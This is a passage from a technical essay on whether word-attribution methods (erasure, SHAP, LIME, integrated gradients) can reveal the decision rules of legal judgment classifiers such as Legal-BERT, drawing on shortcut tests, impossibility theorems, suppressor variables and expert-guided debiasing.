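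No scoring method was consistently best. The paper measures the area between the accuracy curves for removing random words and removing top-ranked words, as a share of the largest possible area. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, integrated gradients scored 57% on sentence pairs and 35% on film reviews. It scored −28% on a synthetic question-answering task, which is worse than random removal, although the uncertainty was large.

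Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new model shows what information remains in the text rather than what the old model used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that relies on one of two equally useful features. If that feature is removed, a new model reaches the same accuracy with the other, and the test wrongly rejects a correct explanation.

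Leakage can work in the opposite direction. Suppose the researcher removes "beaten" from the cases with a violation and "compensated" from the rest. The original classifier gets every case wrong, which exaggerates the importance of these words. A retrained classifier can learn that "compensated" on its own means a violation and get every case right, which makes the words look useless. Madsen, Meade and colleagues saw signs of this in their question-answering results, where accuracy rose slightly after further masking.

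Jethani and colleagues train one substitute model on texts with random words masked and use it to test all methods, instead of training a new model for every ranking. Because the masks in training are random, the substitute can't learn to predict the label from their positions, but it is still a different model from the one under study.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) instead build masking into the original fine-tuning, as Hase and colleagues do. But they mask anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. They then use a statistical test to check whether the masked test inputs resemble the training inputs. A ranking counts as faithful only if masking its top words lowers accuracy more than masking random words. The method would suit a new legal classifier, but not the published Legal-BERT one, which had ordinary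 fine-tuning.

### Planted function words

Planting words that determine the label gives a known right answer, which none of the tests above can provide. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews and labeled each positive or negative at random. They then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. No other word was connected with the label, so a model that ignored the articles would be right only 50% of the time on average.

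The model, an older recurrent network with an attention layer, got more than 97% right, so it must have been using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, a lift of about 1.1 over their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

The model's actual rule here used function words, but the attention weights barely showed this. A researcher who saw a lift of 1.1 for "the" would probably have dismissed it. So neither a low lift nor a high count can establish whether a model relies on function words. However, this result is for attention in a recurrent network and doesn't show that erasure would fail in the same way on Legal-BERT.

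In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the matching articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Attention could therefore clearly identify the matching articles in one run but not in the next, even though accuracy was equally high in both.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some words and then predict from those alone. When the articles were the only clue, these models nearly always selected them. When only half of the articles mattered, some models also picked articles from the other half.

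### Planted tokens in BERT

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT. They added examples with new, artificial tokens to three ordinary datasets and let the tokens determine the label in one of three ways. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, it did so only if another special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

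They confirmed that the models had learned these rules. BERT got at least 99.7% right on test sets where only the planted tokens predicted the label, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The next table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in the film-review dataset with the longer reviews, which average about 200 words.

| Method | Single token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
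|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Average of the gradient's values | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| Gradient × input | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, mask-marker reference | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 99% | 77% | 71% |

The plain length of the gradient did best, although researchers often dismiss it because it has no sign. Averaging the gradient's values instead of taking its length made the results much worse. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages, found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

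Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input did no better than gradient × input, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This counts against using zeros as the default for BERT, despite their advantages on the earlier toy classifier. The mask marker is the safer reference input, but the method still needs a planted-word test on the legal model.

These results come from one training run per model. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary and perfectly predicted the label, so a method that finds them may still miss a weak pattern in common words. Neither study tested erasure on a transformer with planted function words, which would be the most relevant experiment for the Legal-BERT list.

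Two newer papers extend these tests. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) finds that shortcuts change how some attention heads behave, uses those heads to score words, and compares this way of detecting shortcuts with integrated gradients and LIME. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies attribution to features inside a language model instead of input words. On pairs of texts with a known difference, the methods scored 0.79 at locating inserted sentiment and 0.52 at locating deleted sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50.

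That weakness matters for predictions of "no violation", which may depend on what is missing from the facts.

### Agreement between methods

Researchers sometimes support a list of words by showing that another method gives a similar one, but methods often disagree. In one film review, Bastings and colleagues found that the name "eastwood" had the highest score of all words by gradient length, the lowest by gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. These rankings can't all help a researcher who suspects that the model has linked actors' names to a label.

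Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence, because two methods can share a flaw. On the toy classifier with "detained" and "custody", erasure and gradient × input agree perfectly, and both rank "the" first. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, the rankings from different methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects of changing the features.

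Common words also inflate the agreement between methods. Two random selections of 49 words from the same 984-word case share only two or three occurrences on average, but both will almost certainly contain "the" and "of", so their lists of distinct words will overlap much more. Comparisons should therefore use occurrences or lifts instead of the most frequent words.

### Models with random weights

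Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a quick check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones and compute the scores again. If the ranking hardly changes, it can't reflect what the model learned. Jethani and colleagues note that some gradient-based explanations appear not to change when the weights are randomized.

For Legal-BERT, it makes sense to randomise the last layer first and then work down through the earlier layers. If "the" keeps a lift of 1.4 after all layers have random weights, the scoring method or the structure of the network is enough to produce that lift. Randomising the weights also removes what the model learned in pretraining, which shuffling the labels leaves in place.

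Passing this check proves little, because a method can respond to every change in the weights and still rank the wrong words first.

### Asking a language model for its evidence words

A generative model can name the words behind its own answer, but it may just list words that a person would consider important. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested such lists without access to the models' probabilities:

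1. They had the model classify a text, with "unknown" as one of the possible answers.
2. They asked it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the answer without them.
3. They replaced those words with a redaction marker.
4. They gave the redacted text to the model in a new session, so that the earlier conversation couldn't influence the answer.

The list passed if the model could no longer classify the text. Results varied widely by task and model. Lists from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 passed mostly on two tasks, answering simple questions about a short story and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, was by far the best on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

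For legal facts, this test would fail some accurate lists, because the model may still get the answer from another passage that repeats the redacted facts. It could also pass an inaccurate list if the model outputs "unknown" whenever the text contains many redaction markers. Redacting the same number of random words would detect the second problem.

These models are old, and later results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers on similar inputs. Explanations from every model in the study helped, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models weren't consistently better. The explanations were free text, so the result doesn't show that a list of single words would help as much.

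*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to name the word that erasure identifies as most influential. A model trained this way on legal facts would probably also miss repeated words, as erasure does.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit these explanations. A generative model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its output. A researcher can measure the first effect by repeating the unaltered prompt. If the answer changes in 6% of repeats and in 9% of runs after redaction, the redaction accounts for only about three percentage points.

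### A minimum protocol for a legal classifier

The following steps would test a list of evidence words for Task A with a model of BERT's size:

1. Train the classifier with at least five random seeds. For each article that it predicts, score the words by their effect on that prediction, using two different methods, and keep the top 5%.
2. Make a copy of the data and assign Article 6 by coin flip. Change "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the cases with the label and to "a" in the others, then train a new classifier. If it gets well over 50% right on Article 6, check whether each scoring method gives these words a high lift.
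3. Repeat step 2 with a rare punctuation mark, which should be easier to find. Don't use a method that fails both tests.
4. Return to the original classifier. Keep only the listed words, then remove them, and record how many predictions change and by how much the scores move. Do the same with 100 draws of each of the three kinds of control words.
5. Split the list into content words and all other tokens, and test each part against random tokens of the same kind from the same document.
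6. Remove all mentions of a legal subject together, such as every word about detention, and compare this with removing an equal number of other content words.
7. Repeat the ranking with random weights, and repeat steps 4 to 6 on a classifier that had masked texts in its fine-tuning.

Step 4 takes little computing time, about 22 minutes per classifier at the speed assumed earlier. That estimate is for 100 draws of three kinds of control words for 1,000 documents of 512 tokens. Each draw has one run for keeping the words and one for removing them.

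Step 5 tests Chen and colleagues' interpretation most directly. The interpretation would gain support if removing the listed function words and punctuation marks changed clearly more predictions than removing randomly chosen ones, and if this held across seeds. If there were no difference, the model might still respond to function words collectively, but the ranking would give no reason to single out the listed ones.

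## Why a list of words is not yet a decision rule

Suppose a list of evidence words passes all these tests, and each score correctly gives the word's effect on the prediction in its own document. The list still isn't a decision rule, because a rule also determines what the model predicts for other combinations of words, including ones in new cases. To infer a rule from the list, a researcher has to assume four more things:

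1. The words' separate effects show how the model combines them.
2. A list pooled over many cases shows which word mattered for which article.
3. A word that affects the prediction is itself evidence for the label.
4. Scores for the original texts show how the model would respond to different ones.

Each of these can be false even if every score is right.

### One list, four rules

Under a simplified rule of tort law, a defendant is liable if there was a duty of care, a breach of that duty and damage. Suppose a different word stands for each element, and a case contains all three words. The table compares four classifiers that output 1 for this case and 0 for a text with none of the words.

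| Classifier's rule | Output with two words | Output with one word | Shapley value of each word | Erasure score of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three words | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| At least two words | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| At least one word | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Only the first classifier follows the law, but the Shapley values are the same for all four. The three words are interchangeable in each rule, so each gets a third of the total. Erasure scores differ between some of the rules, but not between "at least two" and "at least one". A published list usually gives only the ranking, and the three words would tie in every row.

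To tell the rules apart, the researcher has to run the classifier on all eight combinations of the three words. This is feasible for short lists. Nine content words have 512 combinations, so testing them all takes about as many runs as erasure does for a 512-token document. The result describes how the model combines those nine words in that document, with the rest of the text unchanged.

Pairs of words need only four runs. The interaction between words a and b is

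I(a, b) = f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

Suppose a classifier gives Article 5 a score of 0.80 when the text says that the applicant "was not informed" of the reasons for his arrest. The score is 0.30 without "not", 0.55 without "informed" and 0.45 without either. The interaction is 0.80 − 0.55 − 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.40, which means much of the effect comes from the combination of the two words. A list would contain "not" and "informed" as separate entries, possibly far apart.

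### Pooling across cases

The word "not" can have opposite effects in different cases. It supports finding a violation in "was not informed" and counts against finding one in "was not beaten". If "not" raises the model's violation score by 0.20 in half of its occurrences and lowers it by 0.20 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though every occurrence changes the score.

Pooling evidence words across articles can hide even a serious mistake. Suppose 300 cases concern torture (Article 3) and 300 concern detention (Article 5). A sensible classifier relies on "beaten" in the torture cases and "detention" in the detention cases, while a faulty one does the reverse. Both produce the same pooled list, with a count of 300 for each word. Chen and colleagues pooled the words for all articles in this way, so readers can't tell from their chart which kind of classifier produced it.

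Separate lists for each article solve that problem, but they still don't show whether the classifier used words together or separately. If "duty", "breach" and "damage" each appear 100 times in a list, the classifier may have needed all three words in the same 100 cases, or it may have relied on a single word in each of 300 cases. A researcher can check this by counting how often the words are selected together in the same document, but most published lists don't include these counts.

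### Words that cancel noise

A word can be useful to a classifier without saying anything about the label. Imagine a classifier that reads whole documents and computes a score by counting two words:

score = mentions of "detention" − 0.1 × mentions of "the"

It predicts a violation if the score is above zero. The four kinds of case in the next table are equally common.

| Case | "detention" | "the" | Score |
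|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, 1,000 words | 8 | 60 | 2 |
| Violation, 2,000 words | 16 | 120 | 4 |
| No violation, 1,000 words | 4 | 60 | −2 |
| No violation, 2,000 words | 8 | 120 | −4 |

The classifier is always right. The word "the" makes up 6% of the words in every case, so it has no association with the outcome. Its count still helps the classifier because it indicates the document's length, and longer documents mention detention more often whatever the outcome. A cutoff based only on the count of "detention" gets at most three of the four kinds of case right.

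The classifier predicts a violation if the text mentions detention more than six times per 1,000 words, which is a crude but plausible rule. In the cases without a violation, "the" is the only word that supports the correct answer, so a list of evidence words for "no violation" would contain only "the". A reader of that list might wrongly conclude that the classifier decides by a meaningless word.

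Statisticians call a variable like "the" in this example a suppressor. Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that suppressors make even linear models easy to misread. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular attribution methods treat them. In their simplest example, the label z is −1 or 1, the first feature is z plus noise, and the second feature is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second feature from the first recovers z exactly, so the best linear model gives the two features weights of 1 and −1.

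In the more general version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c · s₁/s₂)²)

In one of the paper's illustrations, c = 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which gives weights of 0.70 and −0.71. The feature with no link to the label has the slightly larger weight in absolute value. With other values, it can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably remove it.

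SHAP, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score if c isn't zero. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared terms that a linear model can't produce, but the correct formula leads to the same conclusion.) In an earlier experiment with 64 features, reported in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, most methods highlighted suppressors. Deletion tests don't reveal the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the model less accurate.

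Haufe's "pattern" method does give the suppressor a score of zero. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example with "the" and "detention", the model's average output is 0 for both the shorter and the longer cases, so its covariance with the count of "the" is also zero. Computing this covariance requires data from many cases as well as the model.

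A reasonable objection to calling these scores wrong is that the model does compute with the suppressor, so a method that explains the model's computation should presumably report it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reply that people use the scores for more than describing the computation. When a hiring model puts weight on gender, for example, a regulator wants to know whether the model uses gender as a sign of ability or to remove a gender-related distortion from another feature, but the score is the same either way. I find this persuasive for evidence words, since lawyers will read a word on such a list as a reason for the decision.

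Nobody has shown that function words act as suppressors in Legal-BERT. Truncation to 512 tokens gives most Strasbourg cases the same length, which leaves little variation in length for the model to correct for. The theory also covers only linear models with two features, and few real words have exactly zero association with the label. But suppression could explain why a word has a high lift and no association with the outcome, and the earlier comparisons with training data can't rule this out.

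### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit on what scores can reveal. The theorems, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, make assumptions about the attribution method and about the models it might have to explain:

- The method is complete (its scores add up to the total change in output).
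- It is linear. If a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get.
- The possible models are moderately rich, which means roughly that they can bend freely between the reference input and the real one. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorems imply that, for such methods, no rule that uses a feature's score to guess whether a small increase in that feature would raise the model's output is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, a rule guaranteed to detect the effect at least 80% of the time when it exists can't also be guaranteed to raise false alarms less than 80% of the time, so its guarantees are no better than those of answering "yes" at random 80% of the time.

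These scores summarise the model's behaviour over a range of inputs, and very different behaviour can produce the same scores. The table illustrates this with two invented classifiers and their word scores for Article 5.

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "warrant" only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "detained" only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the text with both words, "warrant" has a Shapley value of 0.2 and "detained" has one of 0.3 under both classifier A and classifier B. But deleting "warrant" lowers A's score from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises B's from 0.6 to 0.7. A researcher couldn't tell from the Shapley values alone whether mentioning a warrant helps or harms the applicant.

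The theorems show only that the methods can fail in the worst case, and a classifier trained on real judgments may behave far more regularly than B. The theorems also leave room for simple cases. In a linear model, a feature's weight fully describes its effect, and in any smooth model the plain gradient correctly describes very small changes. But these limits on the theorems don't help a researcher who wants to infer a rule for a transformer. To rely on the scores, the researcher would first need other evidence that the model is well behaved.

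Erasure, the method behind the Legal-BERT list, isn't a complete attribution method, so the theorems don't cover it. It would also tell A and B apart, with scores of 0.3 and −0.1 for "warrant", because it directly measures what happens when the word is removed. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model and then running it repeatedly on suitable inputs, which can work better than a complex attribution method.

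*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when features carry nearly the same information. Suppose "detained" and "custody" almost always occur together. One training run may produce a model that relies on "detained", while another produces an equally accurate model that relies on "custody". A faithful ranking would put the two words in a different order for each model, so no ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. The only alternative is to leave them unranked. Averaging the scores over M models in effect does this, because similar words get similar average scores. The variance of the average is proportional to 1/M, so using 25 models cuts the standard deviation to a fifth of its single-model value. But the average describes the training procedure, and any individual model may differ from it.

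Third, Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always point to a change that would alter the outcome and also be robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar scores. For example, an outcome might change if a number rises above 10 or falls below 0. It is better to raise the number when it is 6 and to lower it when it is 4. A score that moves gradually from positive to negative between those points must pass through zero, where it indicates neither direction. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that methods could return several attributions instead of one.

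*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes replacing Shapley values with symbolic methods, which use logic to derive a feature's importance. This is attractive for small models with an explicit structure, but I don't expect it to be practical soon for a model with 110 million parameters.

### Artificial cases with a known rule

Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether good attributions indicate a good rule, using cases for which they had written the rule themselves. The setting is a fictional welfare benefit that the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon invented in 1993 for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant has to meet all six conditions:

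- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have capital of no more than £3,000
- live less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient

Twelve features determine the answer, and the researchers added 52 irrelevant ones. They trained small neural networks on two types of data. In type A, which the researchers consider more realistic, ineligible applicants usually fail several conditions, while in type B each ineligible applicant fails exactly one. The researchers also built test sets in which only one condition varies, so that a network can do well only if it has learned that condition. The table shows the average accuracy of networks with one hidden layer.

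| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Only age and sex vary | Only patient type and distance vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2,400 cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| A, 50,000 cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| B, 2,400 cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| B, 50,000 cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The network trained on 50,000 type A cases was almost perfect on ordinary test data but had largely failed to learn two of the six conditions. On the age test it got 60.2% right, barely more than the 57.5% it would have got by always answering "not eligible". This failure didn't show up in ordinary accuracy because a model that applies only four of the conditions can get 98.95% of type A cases right.

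Steging, Renooij and Verheij's *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* then applies SHAP and LIME to these networks. For the network trained on 50,000 type A cases, SHAP gave high scores to every relevant feature except sex, which matters only for applicants aged 60 to 64. Patient type and distance both scored highly, as they should if the network had learned the condition, yet the network got only 64.4% of cases right when only those two features varied. The list of scores did not show that the network was using the right features in the wrong way.

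The methods did better with the network trained on 2,400 type A cases. Sex and patient type were missing from its top 20 features, and distance scored no higher than the irrelevant ones, so one could correctly infer from the list that the network had not learned the rule. Steging and colleagues conclude that such explanations can reveal when a network has learned a bad rule, but can't guarantee that its rule is sound.

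A companion paper, *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), uses real law. Under the Dutch civil code, someone has to repair damage if five conditions hold, some of which have exceptions. Ten yes-or-no features describe a case, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones, got 98% to 99% right on ordinary tests. The researchers also ran a test that varied only the features that determine whether the act can be imputed to the person. When the act could not be imputed, the network with three hidden layers still predicted a duty to repair 87.5% of the time, according to the paper. The paper's accuracy figures for the same test, 91% to 94%, imply a lower rate for this error, about 48% to 72%. By either measure, the networks mostly or partly ignored a condition that the law requires.

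These experiments show that the problem can occur even under very favourable conditions, with a fixed rule, no ambiguous language and plenty of data. But the networks are tiny and their inputs are neat tables of facts, so we can't infer from them how often a legal BERT model has the same problem.

### Evidence that would support a rule

The single-condition tests suggest a way to test a model on real judgments. A lawyer changes one legally decisive fact, leaves the rest of the text alone and states in advance how the outcome should change. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, did this with 500 Chinese criminal cases. Their legal collaborators altered a fact such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money involved. The researchers checked whether the model changed the article of law it cited, the charge or the sentence in the expected direction.

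| Version of a 7-billion-parameter model | F1 for the charge, ordinary test | Expected change after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Before legal training | 0.573 | 43% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.871 | 61% |
| After further training with JPO | 0.928 | 83% |

The fine-tuned model predicted charges well but failed to respond properly to a decisive fact in 39% of the edited cases. Another comparison shows even more clearly that predicting outcomes and responding to decisive facts are separate abilities. A larger model had written the examples of legal reasoning used for fine-tuning. When Kang and colleagues let that larger model start from the known answer and justify it, the final model's sentencing score fell only slightly, from 0.551 to 0.522, but its success rate on the edited cases fell from 83% to 60%.

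A similar test for Task A could change "a judge reviewed his detention after two days" to "after forty days", which should raise the score for Article 5. Neither "two" nor "forty" is likely to be in a list of evidence words, so the test can reveal a dependence that the list misses. The test also needs edits that should make no difference, such as a new date for an unrelated hearing. Otherwise, a model that reacts to any change of number would pass.

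Testing several values of a fact, such as age, shows where the model's decision changes. In the 1993 welfare experiment, a network trained on type B cases had learned that age matters, but it began to accept women at 45 instead of 60 and men at 50 instead of 65. Changing the age only once, from 30 to 70, would not have revealed these errors.

Tests on new kinds of cases are also useful, but their results are harder to interpret. When the JPO model was tested without retraining, its F1 for the charge fell from 0.928 to 0.836 on cases with several charges and to 0.724 on cases with several defendants. The model had never been trained to assign facts to different defendants, so the drop could reflect a harder task as much as a bad rule. Type B cases are a better model for such tests because they keep the law the same but break the usual pattern of several conditions failing together. For Strasbourg,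 a researcher could collect cases with long descriptions of detention in which the court found no violation of Article 5.

Even a large set of edits covers only some of the possible inputs, but evidence from inside the model can strengthen the case that it would behave the same way on the others. To test whether Legal-BERT combines "not" with "informed", a researcher could take the vector at "informed" from the negated sentence and substitute it for the vector at "informed" in the sentence without "not", one layer at a time. If the score for Article 5 then rises about as much as it does when "not" is in the text, that vector probably contains the combined meaning. Finding the same effect at the same layer in hundreds of cases would be much better evidence of a rule than any ranking of words.

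### Word lists as a source of hypotheses

Word lists can still be useful. In the welfare experiments, SHAP picked out most of the 12 relevant features from a total of 64, which would have saved a lot of work for someone who didn't know the rule. It also revealed one of the bad networks without any specially designed test cases.

Lists are also quick to produce. Erasure scores for 1,000 documents take about 19 minutes of computing time, as estimated earlier. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to edit a case and check the result, 500 edits take 125 hours. It therefore makes sense to use the list to choose which edits to try first.

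Suppose the list for Article 5 contains "remand", "prolonged" and the name of a city. The first two suggest that the model responds to the length of detention, which a lawyer can test by changing the number of months. The city might be a shortcut, a suppressor or an accident of one training run. Replacing it with another city in 50 cases would show whether the predictions depend on it, and repeating the test on models from other training runs would show whether the dependence is stable.

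## Checking the words with legal experts and retraining the model

Lawyers have to notice a suspicious word before they can test it by editing cases. Santosh and colleagues used a simple program to list candidate words, and an expert on the Strasbourg court picked out the misleading ones. They then retrained a classifier built on Legal-BERT to ignore those words, and checked whether its highest-scoring paragraphs better matched the ones lawyers consider relevant.

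### The word "represented"

In the older Strasbourg dataset, the task is to predict whether the court found any violation. Most of the "no violation" training cases are the inadmissible complaints mentioned earlier, which open with a standard sentence about the applicant and their lawyer. "Represented" therefore appears in 68% of the training cases labelled "no violation" and in only 17% of the others. The paper's text links the word to violations, but its table shows the reverse. A program that predicted "no violation" whenever it found this word, and "violation" otherwise, would be right in about three quarters of the training cases.

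When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, trained neural models changed their prediction. The paper doesn't report how often this works, so the result shows only that the word can change a prediction.

The researchers do give a figure for paragraph numbers, the other shortcut in this dataset. The first paragraph number averages 1.8 in the "no violation" cases and 6.1 in the others. A model trained on texts with these numbers had a macro-F1 of 81.23 on ordinary test cases. When the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases, the score fell by about 30 points to 51.16, roughly the score of random guessing. Some of this drop may have occurred because the text looked different from the training texts. But a model trained without the numbers reached 82.67, so the task didn't require them.

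When Chen and colleagues removed the number in front of the text in Task A, which has no inadmissible cases, only about 0.2% of Legal-BERT's predictions changed. A feature that decides predictions in one dataset can be harmless in another, so a researcher has to recheck a list of shortcuts before applying it to a new dataset.

Namazov and colleagues later recounted the labels and found that only 652 of the older dataset's 3,549 training cases without a reported violation were real findings of no violation. The errors included the inadmissible cases and judgments that found a violation without using the keywords the dataset's creators had searched for. In a newer Strasbourg dataset from 2021, 726 of 762 no-violation labels were correct.

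### How the expert got her word list

To find more words like "represented", Santosh and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the label from single words. Each tree had at most three levels of questions, so it used no more than seven words. They then removed those words from the data, trained another tree, and repeated the process. They used LMI, the frequency-weighted measure of association described earlier, to exclude very rare words. Oana Ichim, a co-author who specialises in the Strasbourg court, sorted the resulting short list into legally relevant and misleading words, which takes a lawyer far less time than marking up hundreds of judgments.

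The approach is based on the idea that a large model often picks up the same easy clues as a small one. On the older dataset, the first decision trees were nearly as accurate as the BERT models, and many of the words the trees used also had high integrated-gradients scores in the neural model. Bhambhoria, Dahan and Zhu (2021), in *Investigating the State-of-the-Art Performance and Explainability of Legal Judgment Prediction*, similarly attributed Longformer's improvement to irrelevant information and found that XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, performed comparably.

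For the older dataset, Ichim's list of misleading words was "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of these would fit the standard opening sentence, and none of them seems relevant to whether there was a violation.

The Task A list is more debatable because it contains "arrested", "detained", "hearing" and "investigation" as well as "stated", "could", "also" and "within". Ichim judged whether each word, by itself, could form part of legal reasoning. She rejected "religious" for another task because religion can matter under several articles and the court decides such cases by criteria such as tolerance and pluralism. This standard is reasonable for deciding whether there was a violation, but a Task A classifier also has to identify the article at issue. "Detained" is a sensible clue for Article 5, so another lawyer might well have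 kept it.

Legal-BERT may still use "the", the comma and the full stop, even though none of them is on any of the lists. The researchers split the text at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached to the neighbouring word. And if the trees recorded only whether a word was present, they couldn't have used "the", which appears in every case. The method suits words like "represented" much better than the function words that the 2024 study focused on.

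It also works less well when there are many clues. On Task B, removing the nominated words hardly lowered the trees' accuracy, even after several rounds, because other words on the same topics took their place.

### Training the model to hide the misleading words

Santosh and colleagues then used adversarial training, which sets two parts of a model against each other. The main network turns a case into a single vector, and a classifier predicts the label from it. A second classifier, the discriminator, tries to predict from the same vector which of the misleading words are in the text. The main network's training minimises

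L_label − λ · L_words

where the first term is the error in predicting the label, the second is the discriminator's error, and λ sets the balance. Suppose λ is 0.5, the label error is 0.40 and the discriminator's error is 0.20, so the total is 0.30. If the network changes the vector so that the discriminator can only guess, the discriminator's error rises to 0.69. Even if the label error also rises to 0.45, the total falls to about 0.11. The network therefore gives up a little accuracy to hide the words.

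A gradient reversal layer sits between the main network and the discriminator. It passes the vector on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. This trains the main network to make the words undetectable while the discriminator learns to detect them.

The researchers added similar discriminators for the respondent state and the length of the text. Some states face certain complaints more often than others, and inadmissible cases tend to be short, but neither the state nor the length should influence a ruling.

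Adversarial training may leave information about a rejected word in the vector that one discriminator can't detect but another could. It also suppresses useful words if the expert rejects them. For Task A, this method trains the network to produce vectors that don't reveal whether the text contains "detained", although the network can still use "custody" or "remand".

### Comparison with paragraphs marked by experts

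To see whether the training helped, Santosh and colleagues scored every token with integrated gradients. They then scored each paragraph by squaring its token scores, adding them up and dividing by the square root of the number of tokens. If an expert had marked k paragraphs in a case, they took the model's k highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the share that the expert had also marked. Squaring gives a lot of weight to individual high-scoring words, since one token with a score of 0.4 counts as much as sixteen with a score of 0.1.

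The table shows the results on test cases, in percent. In the last task, the model also receives the list of articles that the applicant invoked.

| Model | Older dataset | Task B | Task A | Task A with allegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 28.22 | 36.65 | 36.65 | 36.65 |
| Ordinary training | 29.73 | 39.07 | 40.10 | 41.36 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.53 | 41.47 | 41.93 | 41.86 |
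| Misleading words also suppressed | 33.77 | 43.34 | 44.48 | 44.39 |
| Words, state and length suppressed | 34.48 | 44.84 | 45.95 | 44.91 |

If the expert marks ten paragraphs in a Task B case, a random ranking finds 3.7 of them on average, the ordinary model 3.9 and the best model 4.5. The standard errors are about 0.3 paragraphs, so the ordinary model is hardly distinguishable from chance.

The improvement from the three discriminators is better supported. In comparisons with the model that only lacked paragraph numbers, the p-value was 0.031 for Task B, 0.008 for Task A and 0.071 for Task A with allegations. On the older dataset, it was 0.013 for the test cases but 0.164 for the validation cases. The Task B result and both Task A results come from the same 50 cases, so they confirm one another less strongly than they may seem to. Accuracy changed little, with micro-F1 falling from 69.28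 to 68.32 on Task A and rising from 77.42 to 78.71 on Task A with allegations.

Ichim also compared visualisations of the word scores for 40 cases, in random order, and rated them from −2 to 2. Her average rating for whether the highlighted words were enough to support the prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55. The model without discriminators highlighted scattered single words, while the one with all three highlighted longer passages.

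The first of these models also gave high scores to the beginnings of sentences. Santosh and colleagues believe it was counting sentences to estimate the length of the text. If so, this is a real case of words with no legal meaning ranking highly because they carry information about length, like "the" in the suppressor example.

The marked paragraphs are a limited standard, however. Ichim annotated the 50 cases for the older dataset herself and already knew many of the decisions. Another lawyer had marked the 50 cases for the other tasks, looking for facts that support the applicant's allegations rather than facts that support finding a violation. Court staff also finish the fact sections after the decision, so a model could choose the right paragraphs and still base its prediction on how the staff worded them.

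### Other comparisons with lawyers and courts

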